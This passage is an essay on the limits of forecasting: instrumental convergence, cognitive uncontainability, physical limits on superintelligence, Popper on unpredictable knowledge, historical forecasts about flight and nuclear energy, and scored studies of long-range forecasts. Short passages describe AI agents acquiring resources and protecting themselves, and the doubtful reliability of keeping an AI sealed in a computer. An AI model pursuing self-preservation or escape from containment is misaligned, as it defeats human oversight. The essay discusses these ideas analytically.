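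A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal can still use instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. The reasoning is that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and that an agent can't pursue its goal once it has ceased to exist. The forecaster can therefore expect the agent to acquire such resources and protect itself. Similarly, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

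This argument works for agents that have lasting goals and can get more of what they want by gaining resources. It is much weaker for agents whose goals are modest or nearly complete, and for systems that don't pursue goals across situations. Even where it applies, it describes only a tendency. In chess, almost every plan goes better with more pieces, so a beginner who predicts that a grandmaster will keep the queen is usually right. But grandmasters sometimes sacrifice the queen, and those moves may decide the game.

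### Competition and large-scale regularities

Competition might make agents' goals matter less for predicting their behaviour. If many agents compete for limited resources, those that waste resources tend to be displaced by those that don't, whatever their goals. After enough time the survivors will mostly be efficient users of resources, and a forecaster can predict this without examining them. Bostrom thought that economic rationality would make some aspects of posthuman behaviour predictable if there were several independent competitors, but he suspected that there might not be.

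Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also commented in 1998, was more sceptical. He held that most of what people take for granted comes from evolution, physics at everyday scales and game theory between mortals, and that none of these would survive the singularity. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, scarce resources or more than one agent. An argument from competition depends on the answers. A single agent that controlled everything would face no selection, and rivals that could make binding agreements might stop competing. Selection also takes time, so the argument is little help in predicting the first few years.

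Some forecasts need no theory of agents. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without being able to follow a single molecule, because the details average out. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that large-scale prediction is also possible in some computationally irreducible systems. They took rows of cells like Wolfram's, grouped the cells into blocks, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks directly. They found a simpler large-scale description for some rules that allow no short cut to the full detail, including at least one that can carry out any computation.

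The simpler description may not contain anything a forecaster wants to know. Unlike gas molecules, capable agents can also gain from breaking the regularities a forecaster relies on. A trader who notices a pattern in prices can make money from it, and if enough traders do so, the pattern disappears. The safest regularities are those that agents cannot break or would gain nothing from breaking.

### The tenth century and the air conditioner

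Most of these forecasts assume that the forecaster at least knows what sorts of things are possible. *Strong uncontainability* argues against that assumption, starting with the example of cooling a house. Someone from the tenth century could suggest living somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that they didn't know. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

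Strong cognitive uncontainability is an agent's ability to win using options of this kind, which others could neither imagine nor recognise beforehand as successful. This goes beyond the difficulty that Deep Blue posed, because a chess beginner may not see why a move is good but knows all the rules that make it good, while the tenth-century householder lacks some of the relevant rules. Yampolskiy uses "unknowability" and "cognitive uncontainability" as other names for unpredictability, but the distinction is useful because a coin toss is unpredictable even to someone who understands everything about coins.

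The main argument that superintelligences would have this ability is by induction from history. People in the tenth and twentieth centuries belonged to the same species and had much the same brains, so a difference in accumulated knowledge was enough to produce it. Every earlier generation was ignorant of important laws, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to know them all. A second argument concerns particular subjects, such as human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood. The ways people have found to exploit it have often come as a surprise, so there are probably more to find.

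Some limits apply to any agent, however capable. No agent can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses while following the rules. Chemistry provides a more useful example. Chemists have tested its rules with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but leave nuclei unchanged, and a lead nucleus has three more protons than a gold one. Particle accelerators can remove protons and have turned minute quantities of lead into gold, so a forecaster would be wrong to conclude that no method could work.

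Another reply uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe looks empty although other civilisations have had ample time to spread. If faster-than-light travel to new places were possible, even very distant civilisations could have reached us by now, so their apparent absence would be harder to explain. This is weak evidence against such travel, because there may be no other civilisations. Vinge had suggested that they might exist but be too strange for anyone to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, because he expected a superintelligence to colonise space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

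The historical argument most weakens forecasts that an agent will be *unable* to do something. For example, a plan to keep an AI sealed inside a computer relies on somebody having thought of all the ways out. The entry leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a seal, with no rich channel for output, is nearer 20% or 80%.

Forecasts that an agent will succeed are less vulnerable. If our tenth-century householder had learned that people a thousand years later would know vastly more and would dislike hot rooms, the householder could reasonably have predicted that they would have cool rooms. But the householder could not have foreseen that some refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, because nobody was aiming at that. Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster can be confident about the outcomes an agent is trying to achieve but not about the side effects, which can matter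 more to everyone else.

### Limits on any mind

The reply from chemistry suggests looking for other things that no agent can do. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took this approach in the 1998 exchange, beginning with what "unpredictable" should mean. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. To make a useful prediction, a forecaster only has to judge some possible futures more likely than others, for example by ruling some out.

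Nielsen's main example was faster-than-light signalling. Under special relativity it would also allow messages to the past, which, together with other evidence, makes it very likely to be impossible for anyone. He also argued that people can discover such limits long before their technology reaches them. In 1982, for example, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary quantum mechanics available since the 1920s. Vinge recalled suggesting that superhumans could attain any goal that a person could state and objectively check, but conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals they could not attain.

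Some of these laws are probably as incomplete as tenth-century science was, but a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics because relativity gives practically the same answers at low speeds. Exclusions are therefore most reliable in conditions that people have tested thoroughly, and least reliable at extreme energies or in subjects such as psychology that have no comparable laws.

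Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, update this approach. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They argue that such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limits.

| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light; there are also limits on the energy cost and speed of computation and on how much information fits into a space |
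| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough have to run at the world's own pace |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need more computation than any practical machine could do |
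| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop |

Some of these limits lead to fairly concrete forecasts. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. Light needs about 0.04 seconds to cover the diameter of the Earth, so if the mind had parts on opposite sides of the planet, each part would do nearly twelve hours' worth of human thinking while a message travelled between them. Such a mind would have to be compact or have parts that worked largely on their own. It would also experience a year-long experiment as a million years of waiting. Max More argued in 1998 that very fast minds would still have to conduct experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

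Limits on observation restrict what an agent can bring about as well as what it can know. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) explains that small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so measurements of finite precision allow prediction only up to a finite horizon. An agent that cannot foresee the distant effects of an action cannot use that action to steer distant events, though it may be able to keep correcting course. The forecast that an agent will achieve its goals is therefore weaker when it must rely on a single early action.

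In complexity theory, it matters whether a limit has been proved or is only believed. Nielsen mentioned a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which ordinary computers provably cannot solve efficiently. Many other supposed limits are conjectures, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that certain logical puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. A forecast that relied on it would have been less reliable than one that relied on the speed of light. Even a proven limit usually concerns the worst case, and good approximate answers often take far less computation.

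Intelligence as a whole also has a theoretical ceiling. AIXI is a mathematically defined agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average across all those environments when simpler ones count for more. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and an agent with a lower average might still beat it in a particular environment. The ceiling therefore gives little idea of what an actual machine would achieve in the real world.

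The same trouble affects the whole list. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. The speed of light and the halting problem are compatible with either answer. To find out whether anyone could stop ageing, a forecaster would need biology that nobody has worked out yet.

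## Whether discoveries can be forecast before they are made

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, which includes biology that nobody has worked out yet. If he was right, a technological threshold could be as hard to forecast beyond as a threshold of mind, because what happens afterward depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and use them to predict its course. His main example was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. He condensed the argument into five steps in the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, and McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, goes through them:

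1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has a misguided aim, and it collapses.

The argument against forecasting discoveries depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The informal reason is that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. Popper found this convincing but did not regard it as a logical proof, and he offered a separate, more formal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the proof's conclusion, that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future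 results. Roughly, a scientist who tried to work out next year's conclusions would have to do next year's work, and would finish too late for the answer to count as a prediction.

Like some of the limits on predicting agents, this is a limit on self-prediction, so it does not apply to an outsider who already has the knowledge. In 1945, American physicists could have described the bomb that Soviet physicists would test in 1949, because they had already built one like it, but humanity as a whole has no outsider who could forecast its discoveries in this way.

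### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the description has already invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept. He also had a political purpose, because he thought that modern rulers justify their power by claiming a managerial competence that they cannot have, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*.

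The example counts against forecasts that have to describe the invention. But the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four people. That forecast could be tested at a set date, and making it requires no idea of a wheel. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions a modern case in which some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

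A combination lock shows how much a forecaster can know without knowing the solution. Suppose a safe's lock has 1,000 possible codes and a thief tries a new one every five seconds. An onlooker can be certain that the lock will open within 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, and that it has about an even chance of opening within 42 minutes. If the onlooker knows what is in the safe, they can also say what the thief will be able to buy. But they cannot name the code, and if they could, they could open the safe themselves.

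Research is rarely this orderly. Scientists seldom know how many ideas they will have to try or whether any of them will work, so dates are much harder to forecast, even when everyone knows exactly what a solution must achieve. According to Carl Ludwig Siegel, whose recollection appears in Constance Reid's biography of David Hilbert, the mathematician compared three open problems in a lecture around 1920. Hilbert expected to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none of them would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. Rodion Kuzmin proved the result about 2 to the power √2 in 1930, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis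 was still open.

Occasionally a forecaster gets the content right as well. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle then found Neptune close to that position. Adams and Le Verrier had correctly stated what an astronomer would see before any astronomer knew it was there. A defender of Popper could fairly say that the calculation was the discovery and that Galle merely confirmed it, but that turns the dispute into one about who deserves the credit, and the forecast was correct either way.

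Such successes are unusual even in subjects with excellent theories. *Emergence* (2025) reports that theorists failed to predict most of the new states of matter that experimenters discovered, even though they knew the laws that the microscopic components obeyed. In one of the few exceptions, Einstein predicted in the 1920s that a sufficiently cold gas would collapse into a single quantum state. Experimenters first produced such a gas in 1995, and he could not have known that it would take them seventy years.

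### Critics and a defender

Popper's claim about future knowledge is true by definition if it means that nobody can already know what people will first learn later. If it means that nobody can anticipate what people will learn, it is a claim about the world, and the prediction of Neptune is a counterexample. An article in Mises Wire objects that Popper relied on the definition, under which a correct forecast of a discovery can never count as a forecast of future knowledge because the forecaster already has the knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers because nobody can know an answer they don't know, which doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer.

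The comparison is slightly unfair. Popper's conclusion depended on knowledge continuing to grow, and the article agrees that it almost certainly will.

The inference from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history is weaker, because a forecaster does not need to foresee everything that influences an outcome. McDonough illustrates the inference with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow food production. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming, but he did not need to. He had already assumed that food production would grow, though only by equal amounts in equal periods, and his mistake was to allow too little for improvements he could not describe.

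As McDonough notes, Popper conceded that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction, and gave the example of economic theories that predict what will happen under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was distinguishing conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional ones. Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, which human society is not. A forecast of what a discovery would allow is also conditional. For example, an engineer can say that a battery with twice the capacity would double an electric car's range, even if no one ever makes the battery.

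Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, points out that the aim in the philosophy of social science is to predict roughly how a social system will develop, with some probability, and that nobody expects to predict exactly what a group will do on a given day. His example is Thomas Schelling's model of a town in which each resident wants only to avoid having too many neighbours of the other type. The town separates into uniform districts. As with Wolfram's cells, nobody can deduce the pattern directly, but a computer can run the model faster than real people move house.

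In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, a review of Popper's book, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) objected that Popper had assembled the historicism he attacked from pieces of different theories. Marcuse often could not tell who had ever held the view under attack, and he called the announced collapse of historicism "somehow premature".

McDonough thinks the argument refutes theories like Marx's, which claim scientific laws and a fixed sequence of stages, but fails against Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive grasp of history instead of a scientific one. His best evidence is that after Marx published, capitalists could read about the faults that were supposed to destroy capitalism and take steps to correct them. Marx's theory was itself new knowledge, and people could use it to make its predictions false, much as Bob can turn left after hearing Alice predict that he will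 turn right. *Revisiting Popper* (2009), a blog post, criticizes Popper's reading of Marx but agrees that sociology and economics cannot provide general theories that predict large historical changes.

McDonough's defence is persuasive because it concerns theories that make sweeping predictions. A law that fixes the order of every stage of history fails if a single discovery changes that order. A prediction that doctors will have a cure for a certain disease by a certain date is a much weaker claim, and Popper's argument gives no reason to think it hopeless.

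### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

A forecaster who cannot describe a discovery may not even know there is one to be made. Before anyone had conceived of the wheel, people had no opinion about how likely its invention was. Because the probabilities of the listed options must add up to 100%, a forecaster who omits an option mistakenly gives its share to the others.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule for revising probabilities when a forecaster becomes aware of a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities and the remaining ones keep their relative odds. Karni and Vierø's rule likewise preserves the relative odds of the existing possibilities when the forecaster adds a new one.

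Suppose that engineers know of two ways to solve a problem, A and B, and that a forecaster gives A a 60% chance of being the one they adopt and B a 40% chance. Then somebody thinks of a third way, C, and the forecaster judges it to be worth 20%. The other 80% goes to A and B in the old proportions:

A: 0.8 × 60% = 48%

B: 0.8 × 40% = 32%

C: 20%

A is still one and a half times as likely as B. If C later proves impossible, ordinary updating takes the forecaster back to 60% for A and 40% for B.

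The rule governs only the ratio between A and B, so the forecaster has to judge C's 20% separately. The rule would equally have allowed 1% for C, with A and B falling to 59.4% and 39.6%, or 50%, with A and B falling to 30% and 20%.

A careful forecaster would reserve some probability for "something else" before anyone proposes C. They could give A 48%, B 32% and the reserve 20%. If someone then proposes C and it seems 15% likely, that 15% can come out of the reserve, leaving 5% for further surprises and no reason to change A or B. But it is hard to know how large the reserve should be, and the rule does not determine that either.

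Forecasters also should not always keep their old odds when they learn of a new possibility. Imagine a forecaster in 1930 who gives a 60% chance that coal will be a country's main source of electricity in 2000 and a 40% chance that it will be hydroelectric dams. The forecaster then hears of nuclear power and gives it 20%. If reactors would replace coal-fired power stations but leave the dams running, the whole 20% should come from coal, leaving coal at 40% and dams at 40%. The rule would keep the 60:40 ratio between them and give coal 48% and dams 32%. The philosopher Anna Mahtani has published other counterexamples.

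Past surprises can sometimes indicate how large the reserve should be. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later wrote about the intelligence explosion, published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a species not yet seen by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If 200 butterflies include 14 species with a single specimen each, the chance is about 14/200, or 7%. A forecaster could similarly collect old lists of expected outcomes and count how often the real outcome was missing. If it was missing from 10 of 50 lists, a reserve of 20% would be a reasonable start.

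Both methods assume that the next case resembles the earlier ones. That is safe enough for butterflies in the same wood, but surprises might become more frequent at a capability threshold. An article in Scientific American argues that certain types of future developments are far harder to foresee, even in principle, than people commonly suppose. If so, no amount of thought would complete the list, though a forecaster could still count how often earlier lists had failed. Even if the probability reserved for surprises were exactly right, it would be of little use to planners, who would know how likely a surprise was but not what it would be.

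### Flight in 1901

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur Wright and his brother Orville tested a glider near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Its wings produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. Wilbur had believed for years that human flight was possible, but he now told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903.

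The remark survives because Wilbur recounted it as his own mistake in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, which Marvin McFarland printed in *The Papers of Wilbur and Orville Wright* (1953). Wilbur added that he had distrusted himself and avoided all predictions ever since. In another account, he recalled saying that people would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetimes. He may therefore have misremembered the exact figure, but in both versions he thought people would eventually fly and was wrong only about when.

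He was also largely right about the form of the solution. Weeks after the disappointing tests, he told an audience of engineers in Chicago that people already knew how to build wings and engines good enough for flight, but not how to balance and steer the machine in the air. Once somebody solved that, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived. The Wrights did achieve the control that their rivals had not, although the wings needed more work than he had suggested. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wing shapes and found that they could not rely on the published figures.

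In August 1901, Wilbur Wright lacked knowledge that he would produce within months. His situation was close to the one in Popper's proof, since he could not have used the wind-tunnel results before he had them. But he could have considered that the lift tables might be wrong and that correcting them might be quick.

The novelist H. G. Wells, who had never built an aircraft, made a better forecast in the same year. He wrote in *Anticipations* that a successful aeroplane would very probably have flown before 1950, and one flew decades before then. His forecast did better mainly because he gave a latest date for flight, while Wilbur gave an earliest one.

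The consequences of the airplane were harder to foresee than the airplane itself. In a 1917 letter, written while both sides in the First World War were fighting partly from the air, Orville Wright recalled that he and Wilbur had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible.

### Nuclear energy from 1903 to 1939

Physicists knew that atoms contained enormous energy long before anyone could release it at will. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change gave out at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical reaction, but nobody knew how to speed the process up.

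Wells read Soddy's popular account of radium and turned it into a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914). In the story, a scientist learns in 1933 how to make heavy elements radioactive and so tap the energy of their atoms. Atomic engines follow in 1953. In a world war in 1956, airmen drop "atomic bombs" that destroy the great cities, and the survivors set up a world government.

Some of this was very close. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie made ordinary elements radioactive in January 1934, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. But Wells was wrong about how the bombs would work. He imagined a faster version of ordinary radioactive decay, so his bombs kept exploding for weeks. He was also writing fiction and gave no probabilities, so the match with 1933 was probably luck.

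Rutherford gave the opposite forecast on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the method he was discussing, which was firing protons at atoms. A hit could release more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed. The method used far more energy than it produced, and it has never become a source of power.

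Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and was annoyed by it. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. The number would double at every step, and after 80 doublings it would be

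2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴,

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Most of the original neutrons could miss, as long as enough of them hit to keep the numbers growing.

Rutherford had considered the idea of a self-spreading reaction long before 1933. A colleague's letter of 1903 mentions his playful suggestion that, with the right detonator, a wave of atomic disintegration might pass through all matter and make the world vanish in smoke. He lacked a mechanism, and by 1933 he was speaking as though the known mechanisms were the only ones. He needed only to drop the word "moonshine" to allow for methods that nobody had yet thought of.

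Szilard knew what kind of element he needed but not whether one existed. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also sent part of Wells's novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst, with a letter suggesting that the writers' forecasts might prove more accurate than the scientists'. Several years of experiments failed to find a suitable element, and on 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty proposing to withdraw the patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the experiment that revealed the splitting of uranium. When the news reached Szilard in January, he asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

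Splitting uranium would start a chain reaction only if it released further neutrons. Early in 1939, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi how likely this was. Szilard recalls the exchange in *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts* (1978), edited by Spencer Weart and Gertrud Weiss Szilard. Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. By the end of March, experimenters in Paris and New York had found the neutrons, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi ran the first reactor.

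Fermi's forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, but one bad score is little evidence that he misjudged the odds in January. Rabi objected to treating Fermi's probability as small, not to the probability itself.

The table sets out what each person foresaw. A dash means that the forecast described here did not cover the point.

| | Would it happen? | When? | How? | What would follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
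| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Yes | Not for fifty years; it took two | Control was the main missing piece; largely right | — |
| Wells, 1914 | Yes, in a novel | Discovery in 1933, war in 1956; bombs came eleven years sooner | Faster radioactive decay; wrong | Ruined cities, which happened, and world government, which did not |
| Rutherford, 1933 | No | — | Right that firing protons at atoms would not yield power | — |
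| Szilard, 1933–34 | Yes, if a suitable element existed | — | A chain reaction of neutrons; right | New sources of power and explosives; right |
| Fermi, early 1939 | 10% | — | Neutrons from splitting uranium; right | — |

Being close to a discovery helped people predict how it would work much more than when it would happen. Wilbur and Szilard both described the central mechanism before anyone had made it work, which an outsider such as Wells could not do. But Wilbur thought success was fifty years off when it was two years away, and Szilard tried to give up his patent within days of the experiment that made it valuable.

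These stories cannot show how often experts misjudge a discovery, because people remember them for how they ended. Suppose that experts give 90% confidence to each of 100 claims that some device will not arrive within twenty years. If they are perfectly calibrated, about ten of the devices will arrive anyway, and a book that quoted only those ten forecasts would make the experts look incompetent, even though the other 90 or so were correct. Wells benefits from the same selection, since nobody reprints the novels of 1914 whose inventions never came. Measuring the error rate requires forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

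## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Several researchers have taken whole sets of old forecasts, including forgotten ones, and counted how many came true. Their results range from 3% to 89%, both because the forecasters differed in skill and because the researchers used different standards for what counted as coming true.

### The RAND panel of 1964

One well-known set of forecasts comes from the RAND Corporation, which began as the research arm of the US Air Force. In the late 1940s its staff started to develop Delphi, a systematic way of collecting expert opinion. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. The designers wanted the experts to exchange reasons, as in a debate, without being influenced by rank or eloquence. By the time RAND published a critical review of the technique, organisations in many countries had used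 it in hundreds of studies.

1. Each expert answers alone, for example by naming the year in which they expect something to happen.
2. The organisers send everyone the median answer and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and ask them to reconsider.
3. Experts whose answers still lie far from the median give their reasons. The organisers summarise these without names, and the others reply with counter-arguments.
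4. Everyone revises again, and the final median becomes the panel's forecast.

Suppose five experts answer 1972, 1975, 1980, 1985 and 2010. The median is 1980, and the organisers ask the expert who answered 2010 to explain. If that expert knows of an obstacle the others overlooked, the others may move to later dates. But if the expert just moves toward the median, the panel agrees more closely although nobody has learned anything.

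Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi method to forecast several decades ahead. Its panels expected reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins was able to check 61 of the report's forecasts and found that 11 had come true on time.

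### Getting the date right

Mullins, an engineer at Bryce Space and Technology, did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents from 1964 to 2000, including UN population projections and NASA surveys of space technology. Mullins left out one that only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 yielded 769 forecasts for at least ten years ahead. Of these, 761 were clear enough to assess, and the researchers could establish what had happened for 435. Only 128 of the 435 were about technology. The rest concerned population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

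A forecast counted as a success if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast period before or after the forecast date. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it. By these rules, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

The rule treats every forecast as a claim about a date, which works badly for some. One 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it passed 380 around 2005. The rule would count this forecast as a success because it allows more than eight years of error on a 28-year forecast, even though the forecaster overestimated the rise by about a quarter.

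Mullins analyzed 423 forecasts after excluding 12 events that had missed their dates by more than 23 years. Of the forecast events, 236 had happened, 152 of them on time. Forecasts based on expert judgment, nearly all of them from the RAND panels, did worse, with 19 of 58 events happening, 10 of them on time. Those 19 came about six years earlier than forecast on average, but this is not enough to conclude that the experts were too cautious, because the average excludes the 39 events that had not happened, where any excessive optimism would show up.

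Mullins concluded that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. But the experts succeeded in only 10 of 58 forecasts, or 17%. Mullins tested whether each method was demonstrably worse than guessing, and failing to show that a method was worse doesn't show that it was better. The 21% is also debatable, because it comes from picking dates at random for events assumed to happen within 59 years.

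The success rate did not seem to fall as forecasts looked further ahead. It was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. However, the permitted error grows with the forecast period, from three years in a ten-year forecast to nine in a thirty-year one, so long-range forecasts could have had much larger errors and still succeeded about as often.

### Whether the technology arrived

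The other large studies mostly tested whether a technology existed by the target date, and did not penalise early arrivals. One of them covered the 100 technical innovations that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century in *The Year 2000* (1967), perhaps the most famous book of professional futurism. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"), and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed (Muehlhauser 2017). The standard was demanding, because a forecast failed with an average of 2.125 if seven experts said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet".

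The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the "pervasive business use of computers". The worst included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives. Mullins scored a different selection of 32 forecasts from the same book by date and counted 12 of them (38%) as correct.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported the highest scores. Working at the US Army Research Laboratory, they collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in or around 2020, taken from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an army study project, a book and a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged the forecasts, with four to ten assessing each one. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had a complete system that had passed its tests, been offered for sale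 or been used, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because that depends on wars and budgets.

Their judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. The share of forecasts counted as correct is 81% if half credit is enough, and 89% if a forecast only had to identify a direction in which research was advancing and still being funded. The last measure is useful to a research manager, but it can count the forecast of a weapon as correct even if nobody had managed to build it.

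In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, discussed a study of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about the future but were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. A small firm, Arb Research, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled one in from the author's average. Among those that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding the in-between ones, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

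| Forecasts | Number scored | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND study, 1964 | 61 | Event close to its date or within the stated range | 18% |
| All forecasts checked by Mullins | 435 | Same rule | 35% |
| *The Year 2000*, list of innovations | 100 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 389, after leaving out 69 ambiguous | Scorers found it unambiguously right | 44% |
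| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | A working system existed; partial credit | 76% |

### Strict and lenient scorers

One of the RAND forecasts was that a "central data storage facility with wide access" for information retrieval would be in use between 1971 and 1991. By the mid-1970s, lawyers and librarians were searching commercial databases such as Lexis and Dialog over telephone lines, so a lenient scorer can mark the forecast correct. A stricter scorer may take "wide access" to mean access for the general public, which would make the forecast wrong, because the World Wide Web opened to the public only in 1991 and most households that use it connected later. The scorers disagree only about the meaning of "wide access," which the panel did not define.

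Reviewers can also disagree about a writer's whole record. Justin Rye judged Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 laughably inaccurate, while Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, reassessed them and found them on the whole bold and accurate. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, yet Arb marked the prediction wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected. The mark is easier to defend if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers.

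Forecasters who grade themselves can report much higher scores than an outside grader would give them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited as support. Luu accepted only predictions that were true as written, and found 4 in 59, or 7%. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and the best of the professional futurists Luu graded got 10%.

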